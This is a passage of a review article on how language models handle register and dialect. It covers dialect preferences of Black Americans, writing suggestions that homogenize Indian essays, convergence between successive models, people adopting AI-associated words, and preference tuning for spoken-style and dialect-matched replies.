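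Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans what they wanted in seven situations, including a work assistant, a customer service bot and autocomplete for text messages. People could choose standard English, African American English, automatic matching, a switch between the two, or no preference. Most favoured either standard English or the switch. They leaned towards standard English for emails and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

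These answers make sense for people who already use different varieties on different occasions. Someone may write to a chatbot as they would to a friend but want a reply they can paste into a job application. The sample was small and recruited online, and most participants had attended college, so other speakers may have different preferences.

In the second part of the study, 228 Black Americans rated texts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Each model had continued an interview or a tweet after seeing two to five real examples of African American English. These are some of the average ratings, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree):

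| Writer | Has dialect features: interviews | Has dialect features: tweets | Mocks Black speech: interviews | Mocks Black speech: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 | −0.57 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 0.99 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.74 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' dialect was about as authentic as real speech. But raters noticed more dialect in the models' texts than in the real ones, which suggests that the models exaggerated it. Most raters didn't find the texts mocking, but Llama's tweets were a clear exception. A chatbot answering a question without examples to copy might do worse.

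Users may not welcome a reply in their own dialect, even if it is authentic. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

A switch would let each user decide, but it would probably have to name the variety in the prompt, which might increase bias. Bui and colleagues found that naming someone's dialect increased bias more than the dialect itself did. They tested descriptions of people rather than requests for a style of reply, so a switch may not have the same effect. Developers could check by comparing the quality of answers with the switch on and off.

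Measures of register and dialect can't show whether a reply in a standard variety is a failure. A reply with a convergence ratio of zero may still be accurate, respectful and what the user wanted. GPT-3.5 kept 2–16% of the features of non-standard varieties, yet speakers of those varieties rated its replies as more respectful than speakers of standard varieties did. To find out whether a reply served someone well, researchers have to check the answer and ask the person.

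### Keeping one's own voice

People seem to adapt to a chatbot about as much as to each other. In Blevins's English data, users' average convergence on function words was 0.035 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.020 to 0.036 for speakers in human conversations. Writing assistants can affect a person's language more directly, because the model's words go into the person's own text.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers then compared the essays using numerical representations of their content and style:

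| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier correctly identifies the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Same test, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The email result is the most striking, because a request for leave gives little reason to mention Indian food or festivals. With suggestions, the classifier did hardly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time. There were only 65 of these emails, so its exact accuracy is uncertain.

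Both groups' writing changed, but the Indian writers' changed more. AI suggestions made Indian essays more like those Americans wrote without them (d = 0.22), and made American essays more like those Indians wrote without them, but to a lesser degree (d = 0.12). The statistical tests make these small differences look more certain than they are, because they treat every pair of essays as independent even though each essay appears in dozens of pairs.

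The content of the essays helps explain the change. One Indian participant writing alone described biryani made in the Malabar style and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with the model's suggestions, wrote about "rich flavors and spices". The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas first for a festival. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

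Indian participants also accepted more of the suggestions. About 53% of their text came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans, which may be part of the reason their essays changed more. Comparing essays with equal amounts of AI text would help separate this effect from that of the model's cultural leanings. Suggestions saved the Indians 35% of their writing time and the Americans 30%, so people may accept some loss of their own style to write faster.

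Only one of the reported changes involves a feature on Biber's list. The Indian writers used a less varied vocabulary than the Americans without suggestions, and the difference disappeared when both groups had suggestions. More varied vocabulary lowers a text's score on Biber's first dimension, so in this respect the Indian essays became less like conversation. But essays this short are poorly suited to a full Biber analysis, and the study didn't include a base model for comparison, so it can't show whether preference tuning contributed.

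## Are successive models becoming more alike?

Between 2024 and 2026, models became more alike in the overall content of their answers and in their use of lists, but less alike in wording, length and several other features. Individual models also became more repetitive. No published study seems to have tracked whether the gap between conversation and academic prose is shrinking from one release to the next.

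### Three changes that are easy to confuse

"Homogenization" can refer to at least three changes. A model's average can move away from the human average, texts within a register can become less varied, and the gaps between registers can shrink. These invented scores on Biber's first dimension show a shift in the average and a shrinking gap:

| | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 35 | 15 | −20 |
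| Fiction | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Academic prose | −15 | −16 | −1 |
| **Average of the three** | 6.7 | −2 | −8.7 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 50 | 31 | −19 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from conversation, which is also why the range shrinks from 50 points to 31.

The table doesn't show how much conversations vary within a register. Suppose five human conversations score 20, 28, 35, 42 and 50. Five by the model could average 15 and be just as varied, with scores of 0, 8, 15, 22 and 30, or much less varied, with scores of 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17.

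None of these changes necessarily makes different models more alike. Two companies' models could both lose range in register, with one writing everything chattily and the other formally.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia articles with texts by GPT-3.5 on the same topics. The gap between the two registers was smaller in GPT-3.5's texts, but variation within each register was not clearly different. Their factor analysis of 20 grammatical features produced a first dimension much like Biber's. The students' essays were much less dense than the human Wikipedia articles, but GPT-3.5's essays and articles were both about as dense as the human articles.

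In a separate analysis of function words, GPT-3.5's essays varied less than the students' on one dimension but more on the other, even though 50 different students wrote the human essays. The results on the main dimension also depended on the prompt. GPT-3.5's essays and articles were indistinguishable when the researchers asked for 1,000 words and told it to "pretend to be a college student", but they differed clearly with a simpler request. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and we can't tell from one model whether successive models are becoming more alike.

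Variation doesn't always shrink, either. The models that Nieth and colleagues tested varied more than people in conversation.

### Two generations of news writing

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared news writing by older and newer models. Each model was asked to write the opening paragraph of a *New York Times* article, given the headline and the first three words. The older models were Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of the original Llama. The newer ones were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

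They analyzed the sentences with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. It assigns each phrase to a construction and each word to a "lexical type", which is like a very specific part of speech. For example, one type covers verbs like "said" when a clause follows.

To measure variety, the team borrowed two formulas that ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat:

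> Shannon index = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
>
> Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type *i*. The Simpson index is the chance that two constructions picked at random are of different types. The Shannon index is more sensitive to rare constructions. If a text uses four types of construction equally often, its Shannon index is 1.39 and its Simpson index is 0.75. If one type makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the indices fall to 0.94 and 0.48.

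People used the most varied constructions, and the newer models used the least varied. The difference between the two generations of models was larger for lexical types, where the older models were more varied than people. A lexical type is a class of words, so a model with a large vocabulary could still score low if it mostly used ordinary nouns, adjectives and transitive verbs. These types were the most characteristic of the newer models.

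Pronouns such as "I", "you" and "we" were more characteristic of the older models. In news, these words often appear in quotations, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. A model's text can therefore lose involved features because it quotes fewer people, even if the rest of the prose stays the same.

Sentence length changed as well:

| Source | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of up to 15 tokens | Fragments |
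|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 sample | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Older models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 sample | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Newer models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

But the older models were all base models and the newer ones were all tuned, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's generation from that of tuning. The prompts also differed. The older models just continued the text, while the newer ones were told to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of "several sentences", with two or three given as an example. Fitting a story into two or three sentences could easily produce long sentences and few fragments.

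Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, compared writing by 11 models with writing by people across eight kinds of text. They found that the newer models' texts varied by similar amounts, which they interpreted as homogenization. However, two models can vary by the same amount around very different averages.

### Tuned models from 2024 and 2026

Comparing tuned models with other tuned models gives a different result. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) started with texts that six models had written in 2024 about climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. They gave the same prompts to six more models in 2026.

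Rudnicka and Juzek then analyzed the 150 most frequent words in the texts about health misinformation. The strongest pattern separated the 2024 texts, where words such as "information", "individuals", "significant" and "promoting" were typical, from the 2026 texts, where words such as "because", "not", "but" and "do" were typical. They describe the newer style as more direct and the older one as more formal and nominalized. "Because" and "not" are also involved features on Biber's list, so on this topic the newer models may have moved slightly towards speech.

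Contractions are less consistent. These are the rates per million words for some of the models:

| Model | Year of the texts | Contractions per million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1,085 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 2,550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 5,502 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1,564 |

The average rises sharply, but mostly because of Claude Haiku 4.5. The median rises from about 2,750 to 3,580. Even that small increase depends on Mistral Nemo, which the researchers put in the 2026 group although it came out in mid-2024. If it counts as a 2024 model, the median falls from about 2,960 to 2,260.

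Contractions with "not", such as "don't" and "isn't", increased more consistently. Even excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, the 2026 models averaged nearly nine times the 2024 rate. Models may have become more conversational, or they may more often deny one thing before asserting another ("It isn't a lack of facts, it's a lack of trust"), a pattern as common in opinion columns as in conversation.

These results weaken the idea that each generation of tuned models moves further from speech. Models released around the same time can also differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 25 times as many contractions as GPT-5.4 Mini.

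### Similar ideas in different words

Most research on whether models are converging measures content, using embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings). *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It measures the distance between the embeddings of answers by different companies' models released around the same time.

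The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. It fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, for 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. The trend was downward for both tasks in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different selection of models.

A smaller distance between answers doesn't necessarily mean that the models' typical answers have moved closer together. For any single measurement, such as a score on Biber's first dimension:

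> average squared difference between A's and B's texts = variance of A + variance of B + (average of A − average of B)²

Suppose two models average 10 and 14 on some measure, each with a variance of 20. The average squared difference between an answer from one and an answer from the other is 20 + 20 + 16 = 56. If both variances fall to 10 and the averages stay the same, it drops to 36. The models look more alike only because each has become more repetitive. The same reasoning applies to embedding distances. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model for each prompt, so they couldn't measure how much of the fall in distance came from models becoming more repetitive.

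To study change over time, Qiu and colleagues used one release from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). Each model answered 279 open-ended prompts at least 30 times each, and the researchers compared the answers on their 25 measures.

Answers by the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed. Answers by different models became *less* alike on 14 of 21. These are some of the changes in the distance between models from 2024 to 2026:

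| What the researchers compared | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer uses lists | −39.8% |
| Number of paragraphs relative to length | −22.3% |
| Overall content (embeddings) | −10.0% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| How common the words are | +32.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock openings, such as "Certainly!" | +85.1% |
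| Stock closings, such as "I hope this helps" | +169.0% |

So models have come to share general subject matter and layout, while their wording has moved apart. The rate of function words is especially relevant to register, because dense prose has fewer of them. The typical difference between two answers by the same model fell from 2.9 to 2.5 function words per 100, but the difference between answers by different models rose from 4.0 to 5.2. Greater repetition can't explain that rise, since it would bring the answers closer together.

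Embeddings may also miss much of what readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. The embedding scores correlated with the ratings for meaning at 0.42, but with the ratings for form at only 0.14. The form ratings depended heavily on whether both answers used lists.

The trend comes from only five models a year, all fairly small. Qiu and colleagues tested its reliability by resampling the prompts, not the models, so one unusual release could have a large effect on the trend. The 25 measures also overlap, so "14 of 21" does not mean 14 independent findings.

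### Alike compared with what?

A 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues called the similarity between models' answers an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, though they don't rule one out. They also found that better prompts reliably made answers more varied.

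The choice of comparison also matters for Qiu and colleagues' results on 18 recent models. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between two answers by the same model, 0.176 between answers by different models, and 0.895 between random answers, usually to different prompts. They combine the three into a similarity score:

> similarity = (random − between models) ÷ (random − same model) = (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91

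A score of 1 would mean that different models' answers are as close to each other as repeated answers by one model. Answers by different models were 74% further apart than that. The score makes them look nearly identical mainly because random answers are so far apart. A more useful baseline would be the distance between different people's answers to the same prompts, which the study didn't include.

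### Similarity between two models after each training stage

Qiu and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, then slightly to 0.164 after RLVR. The answers also became more alike in their sentences and wording, but the models increasingly differed in how often they used headings and stock openings and closings. Their difference in vocabulary variety grew during DPO and shrank during RLVR.

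Preference tuning therefore brought the content of these two models' answers closer together without making their style uniform. Both models come from Ai2 and learned partly from GPT models' judgments, which might explain the result. Models from competing companies may behave differently.

To limit the effect of formatting, Qiu and colleagues removed requests for a particular style or format from the prompts. They also stripped out formatting symbols, tables and code before measuring grammar and vocabulary. But they kept the words in lists, so list items without verbs could still affect the results.

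Base models needed sample answers to imitate, and the researchers tried samples with and without formatting. They discarded 24% of the Olmo base model's answers as unusable when the samples were unformatted, compared with 9% when they were formatted. They therefore used the base models only as a rough reference.

### How to monitor new releases

Existing studies already contain most of the parts of a monitoring procedure:

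1. Give every release the same prompts in several registers, including private conversation. Keep some prompts unpublished, since Milička and colleagues note that developers often train models on public benchmarks.
2. Compare the results with a fixed collection of human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. BE21 could supply the writing and the Spoken BNC2014 the conversation. Models may have seen these texts in training, so check for copying. Milička and colleagues inspected their models' continuations of BE21 and found none that reproduced the original.
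3. Cut all texts to the same length and use the same version of the same tagger. Clean up the punctuation first, because Rudnicka and Juzek found that models used eight different characters as apostrophes, and ordinary searches missed some of the contractions.
4. Rerun an old model each time. When Rudnicka and Juzek reran Mistral 7B, its overall style hardly changed, but it used 23–25% more contractions than in the 2024 texts. A change of that size in a new model could come from software or settings.
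5. Draw repeated samples of human texts and measure how much they differ from one another, as Nieth and colleagues did.
6. Report the average for each register, the variation within it, the gaps between registers and the differences between models separately.

Every release needs its own test because a trend can reverse from one version to the next, as it did when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote less compressed prose than Opus 5.

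The number of texts determines how small a change the procedure can detect. Suppose each register has 200 texts and scores within a register have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of an average is then 10 ÷ √200 = 0.7 points. Two samples of that size from the same source will usually have averages within 2 points of each other and standard deviations within 1.4. The gap between two registers' averages will usually differ by no more than 2.8 points from one set of samples to the next.

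Here are invented results for two releases of a model:

| | People | Usual limit of chance differences | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, average | 35 | 2 | 15 | 22 |
| Academic prose, average | −15 | 2 | −16 | −15 |
| Gap between the two | 50 | 2.8 | 31 | 37 |
| Conversation, standard deviation | 10 | 1.4 | 9 | 5 |

Release 2 writes more involved conversation and separates the two registers better, but its conversations are much more like one another. A single score for "distance from human text" could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how it weighted these changes.

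### Are people starting to sound like models?

The human standard may be changing too, if people pick up the language of chatbots. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for this in speech, because it is hard to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a recent text. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. Half the episodes came from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025.

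They counted 20 words that researchers associate with AI, along with 87 synonyms for comparison. These are some of the changes:

| Word | Uses per million words, before | Uses per million words, after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | No |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | Yes |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | Yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | Yes |
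| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | Yes |

Fourteen of the AI-associated words became more common and six became rarer. The rates of the AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average (the mean natural log of the ratio of later to earlier rates was 0.210). The rates of the synonyms rose by about 3% (0.033), which could be chance.

The 23% is an average in which Anderson and colleagues limited the influence of common words, so rare words like "surpass" count for more than they otherwise would. The combined rate of all 20 words rose only 4%, from 214 uses per million before 2022 to 223 afterwards.

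The study also doesn't show that chatbots caused the change. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. "Align" may have become more common because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's podcast also made up 31% of the words in the later period, up from 21% in the earlier one, although each podcast contributed equal numbers of episodes from the two periods. If he and his guests already used "surpass" more than other speakers, its overall rate would rise even if nobody changed how they talk. Comparing the periods within each podcast would avoid this problem.

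*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) also found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in spontaneous speech, and it provides stronger evidence that ChatGPT caused the change. The researchers ran a placebo test, which checks whether the analysis finds a similar shift around a date when nothing happened. It indicated that the shift was specific to ChatGPT's launch. They also ran an experiment on whether people pick up words by chatting with a model, but they tested participants only once, shortly after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer in speech.

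People may also start avoiding a word once they associate it with AI. According to Anderson and colleagues, "delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in medical abstracts between 2024 and early 2025.

So far, these changes are too small to have much effect on a register score. Nine extra words per million is about one in every 110,000, so most 400-word samples wouldn't contain any. Human grammar seems fairly stable too, at least in professional news. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that the variety of constructions in the *New York Times* hardly changed between the two samples.

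New collections of human writing have a different problem, because some of the texts will be partly or wholly written by models. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compares changes in the variety of Reddit posts, local news and academic preprints with the share of texts that appear to be AI-generated. Such a comparison can't easily distinguish people who have changed how they write from people who paste in chatbot text.

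A monitoring project should therefore keep its old human texts and also record new conversations every few years. If the gap between a model and current speakers shrinks from 20 points to 17, comparing both with the old texts will show whether the model became more conversational or the speakers became less so.

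## Should models sound more like speech, and can they be trained to?

Speech-like language suits some uses better than others. A voice assistant has to be easy to follow by ear, but someone reading an explanation may prefer planned prose. A human-like tone can also make people trust a chatbot too much. Developers can train models to give better spoken answers, for example by preference tuning. It is less clear that any method teaches a model to take part in a conversation as people do.

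### Reading an answer and hearing it

Readers can slow down, skip ahead or go back over a difficult sentence, so a long, carefully organized answer may suit them. Listeners have to take the words as they come. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer 80 everyday requests. People then rated the answers from 0 to 2, either as text or as audio:

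| Quality | Read as text | Heard as audio |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Suitable amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Easy to understand | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Helpful | 1.95 | 1.95 |

About 90% of the low marks for length went to answers that were too long. The same answers suited readers better than listeners, so training a model to write everything for the ear could make its written answers worse. But these ratings don't show that readers want dense grammar. A well-planned explanation can still use verbs where a report would string nouns together.

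### Do people want chatbots to sound human?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measure how human-like a text's tone is. They use GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how probable the text is after different opening words:

> human-like tone = ln(probability after "He said" or "She said" ÷ probability after "It said")

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it comes from people more often than from things, while computer code gets a negative score. Four students labelled a sample of texts as human-like or not, and their labels generally agreed with the scores.

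Texts with high scores contain more pronouns, especially "I", and have shorter words and sentences. The measure therefore overlaps with Biber's first dimension, but what a text claims also affects its score. For example, when a user asked one model how old it was, it gave the false but human-sounding reply "i am 30 years old".

Cheng and colleagues scored over 400,000 examples from five collections in which people had chosen between answers to the same prompt. In every collection, the preferred answers were on average 1% to 4% less human-like in tone. The difference was largest, at about 4%, in PRISM, which has many conversations about values and politics. Preferred answers there averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08, and e^0.04 ÷ e^0.08 is about 0.96. For greetings, people chose the more human-like answer slightly more often, but that could be chance.

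The answers in these pairs differed in more than tone. In one pair, a user asked how to animate part of a web page when it comes into view. The preferred answer explained how, and the rejected one asked for more context. The person may simply have wanted the explanation. Training on many such pairs could also teach a model to ask fewer questions, including the clarifying questions that Shaikh and colleagues found missing.

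In a second experiment, which controlled for more of this, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. Participants then compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the tone clearly differed. They preferred the less human-like answer for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the new answers more to the point, or disliked an AI saying it was sorry. Others preferred the original answers because they were friendlier.

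Tuning also raised the model's score from 0.65 to 0.70 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones. The score after DPO on randomly chosen preference pairs was 0.67. Some of the gain may be superficial, because "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers in one mathematics test and in almost none of the right ones. A model that had learned to avoid "I" would do well there without being better at mathematics. Training in the opposite direction, towards a more human-like tone, lowered the score to 0.51 or less, though the uneven use of "I" in that test may have exaggerated the drop.

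A human-like tone can mislead people even when they like it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites research in which conversational explanations made people rely more on an AI, even when it was wrong.

Other evidence is less worrying. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a more human-like design didn't increase trust overall, although an exploratory analysis found an increase among Brazilian participants. In the paper's first study, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just talked to. This conflicts with the small preference for a less human-like tone in Cheng and colleagues' collections, but the questions were different.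 People may want a more human-like AI in general and still choose the more direct answer.

A model can also use the grammar of speech without pretending to be a person. "You'll need to let the dish cool first, or it'll crack" addresses the listener and has two contractions but makes no claim about feelings or experiences. Developers could therefore train for conversational grammar and discourage false claims separately.

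### Where speech matters

Speech-like answers matter most for voice assistants. Cho and colleagues point out that people who can't read because of blindness or illiteracy rely on these assistants to use modern technology.

Simulated users also need to sound like people talking, since Naous and colleagues' experiment suggested that unrealistic ones can make a chatbot look more capable than it is. Fictional dialogue does too, since a teenager who talks too formally can spoil a scene.

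These uses require different kinds of speech. A voice assistant should be easy to follow, and few people would want it to stumble over its words. A simulated user should hesitate and leave things out as often as real users do. Characters in novels usually speak more tidily than people in recordings, so published dialogue would be a better reference corpus for them than phone calls.

### Training on what listeners prefer

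To tune models for speech, Cho and colleagues collected about 20,000 pairs of answers. Several models wrote the answers from varied instructions, so that some would suit speech better than others. Annotators heard a synthetic voice read both answers in each pair and chose between them without seeing the text.

The researchers used these choices to tune two already tuned models, Falcon 7B Instruct and OLMo 7B Instruct. They tried DPO and a form of RLHF, with similar results. They also wrote a detailed prompt, based partly on advice to radio journalists, telling the model to use simple words and sentences and no brackets or lists. If an answer had many steps, the model was to give only the first three to five and then ask whether the user was ready for more.

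| Model and method | Words per answer | Reading ease (higher is easier) | Depth of sentence structure | Symbols a voice can't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, original | 211 | 51.1 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| OLMo, detailed prompt | 141 | 53.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| OLMo, prompt and examples | 109 | 49.0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 50.9 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| OLMo, DPO with prompt and examples | 96 | 51.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
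| GPT-4, original | 182 | 52.5 | 6.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 37 | 75.1 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

Listeners preferred DPO combined with the prompt and examples to the prompt and examples alone, by 19.2 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Overall, they judged the combined method better than the original model or tied with it in 76.2% of comparisons. Each comparison between two methods used only 60 pairs of answers.

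OLMo's answers became much shorter, but their sentences didn't become simpler. Falcon's answers were already short, and the combined method lengthened them from 45 to 51 words while raising their reading ease from 49.7 to 69.5. Listeners therefore didn't just prefer short answers. GPT-4, with the detailed prompt and no extra tuning, changed more than either small model. These models are now old, but a developer with a capable current model should probably try a prompt before tuning.

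### Spoken answers in Japanese

Spoken Japanese differs from written Japanese in its polite verb endings and its sentence-ending particles, which signal the speaker's intent. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned a model that takes spoken requests and writes answers for a synthetic voice to read.

They also built a test, SpokenElyza, from a set of 100 written tasks. They kept the 36 that made sense in speech and had a language model rewrite the reference answers in a spoken style. They dropped two because the answers were still too long, which left 34. A native speaker listened to each answer and corrected it where necessary. Another language model scored the tuned model's answers from 1 to 5. An accurate answer in written style gets a 3, one in natural spoken Japanese gets a 4, and one that is especially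 easy to follow by ear gets a 5.

The training combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

> loss = w × DPO loss + (1 − w) × SFT loss

Scores on SpokenElyza generally rose with *w*, so the contrast between spoken-style and written-style answers seems to have helped more than imitating the spoken ones. When the training data were casual chat, too much SFT also made the model worse at following instructions.

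| Version | Score on SpokenElyza | Score on the written tasks | Words per spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.91 | 3.97 | 326 |
| Before tuning, with a prompt asking for speech | 2.94 | Not reported | 66 |
| Tuned | 2.97 | 3.78 | 302 |
| Tuned, with the prompt | 3.44 | Not reported | 78 |

Tuning alone hardly helped, raising the average score by 0.06, or about two marks out of a possible 170 across 34 answers. The prompt alone cut the answers' length by four-fifths but barely changed the score, perhaps because the model left out too much. Tuning and the prompt together raised the score by 0.53. Tuning lowered the score on the written tasks by about 5%, and the prompt might have lowered it further.

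The test is small. The language model that rewrote the test's reference answers also scored many of the training answers for how well they suited speech, so the tuned model may have learned to produce what the scoring model rates as spoken Japanese. Using a different model as the final judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Even so, the English and Japanese studies show that preference tuning can make answers more like speech instead of more bookish, if the training pairs favour answers that work well when spoken. Neither study counted Biber's features, so we don't know whether the tuned models used fewer nouns or more pronouns.

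### Matching a dialect without exaggerating it

When Kou and colleagues added preference pairs that simply rewarded dialect, the model began using dialect with Standard English speakers too. They designed "calibrated accommodation pairs" to prevent this. For each request, they prepared three replies:

1. **Standard:** the model's own reply to the Standard English version of the request.
2. **Matched:** the same reply with dialect features added to some sentences, at a rate as close as possible to the user's and never above 1.25 times it.
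3. **Exaggerated:** the same reply with dialect features in every sentence that could take them.

The three replies form three kinds of pair. The numbers in brackets are invented rates per 100 words, for a user whose own rate is 4:

| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | What the pair penalizes | Share of the new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Matched (4) | Standard (0) | Too little dialect | Half |
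| Dialect | Matched (4) | Exaggerated (10) | Too much dialect | A quarter |
| Standard English | Standard (0) | Exaggerated (10) | Unwanted dialect | A quarter |

The researchers trained OLMo 2 1B on 60,000 of these pairs and 120,000 ordinary ones. The new pairs covered African American English and Singlish, again with some features of each withheld for testing. They compared the results with a control model whose added pairs contained only Standard English replies:

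| Measure | Pairs that only reward dialect | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in matching the withheld features | 0.043 | 0.173 |
| Extra dialect features per 100 words for Standard English users | 0.560 | 0.001 |
| Singlish features, relative to the user's rate | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English features, relative to the user's rate | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Change in instruction following | −0.3 points | +2.1 points |

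The calibrated pairs did no detectable harm to instruction following, since the change could be due to chance. Matching also improved by 0.150 for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which weren't in the new pairs.

The first row overstates the advantage of the calibrated pairs, because the researchers had built the other pairs with an older program. When they rebuilt those pairs with the new program, the gain was 0.201, but the model used Singlish features at over ten times the user's rate. So the main advantage of the calibrated pairs is that a model trained on them overuses Singlish features less.

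Removing one kind of pair at a time shows what each contributes. Without the pairs that penalize too much dialect, matching rose by 0.583, but the model used over seven extra dialect features per 100 words even when the user asked for Standard English. Without the pairs for Standard English users, almost all the gain disappeared. Fine-tuning on the matched replies alone, with no other replies for contrast, produced no gain and lowered instruction following by 5.9 points. The Japanese study also found that training needed this contrast.

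The method still failed three of the five criteria that the researchers had set in advance. Replies to speakers of African American English still used dialect far less often than the users did. The model also kept some dialect when a user asked for Standard English, which would annoy the many speakers who want a standard reply. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was 0.017, below the required minimum of 0.02.

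Kou and colleagues tested the design only on dialect, but developers could try it on register. For a casual user, the preferred answer would be moderately casual, and the rejected answers would be a stiff one and one full of slang.

### Fine-tuning on the target register

A more direct method is to fine-tune a model on human texts in the register it should use. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked GPT-4o for casual tweets on set topics and compared their grammar with that of 11,000 human tweets. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 2,000 other human tweets and repeated the comparison.

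Their measure runs from −1 to 1. If someone picks one generated tweet and one human tweet at random, it is the chance that the generated one has more of a feature minus the chance that it has less:

| Feature | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Private verbs, such as "think" | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Dropped "that" | 0.18 | 0.03 |
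| Adjectives before a noun | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Nominalizations | 0.11 | 0.05 |

When asked to be casual, GPT-4o used more conversational features than people did, such as contractions and "I think", but also more adjectives and nominalizations. Fine-tuning removed most of both differences. Some of the improvement may come from length, since GPT-4o's original tweets were longer than the human ones and so had more room for each feature.

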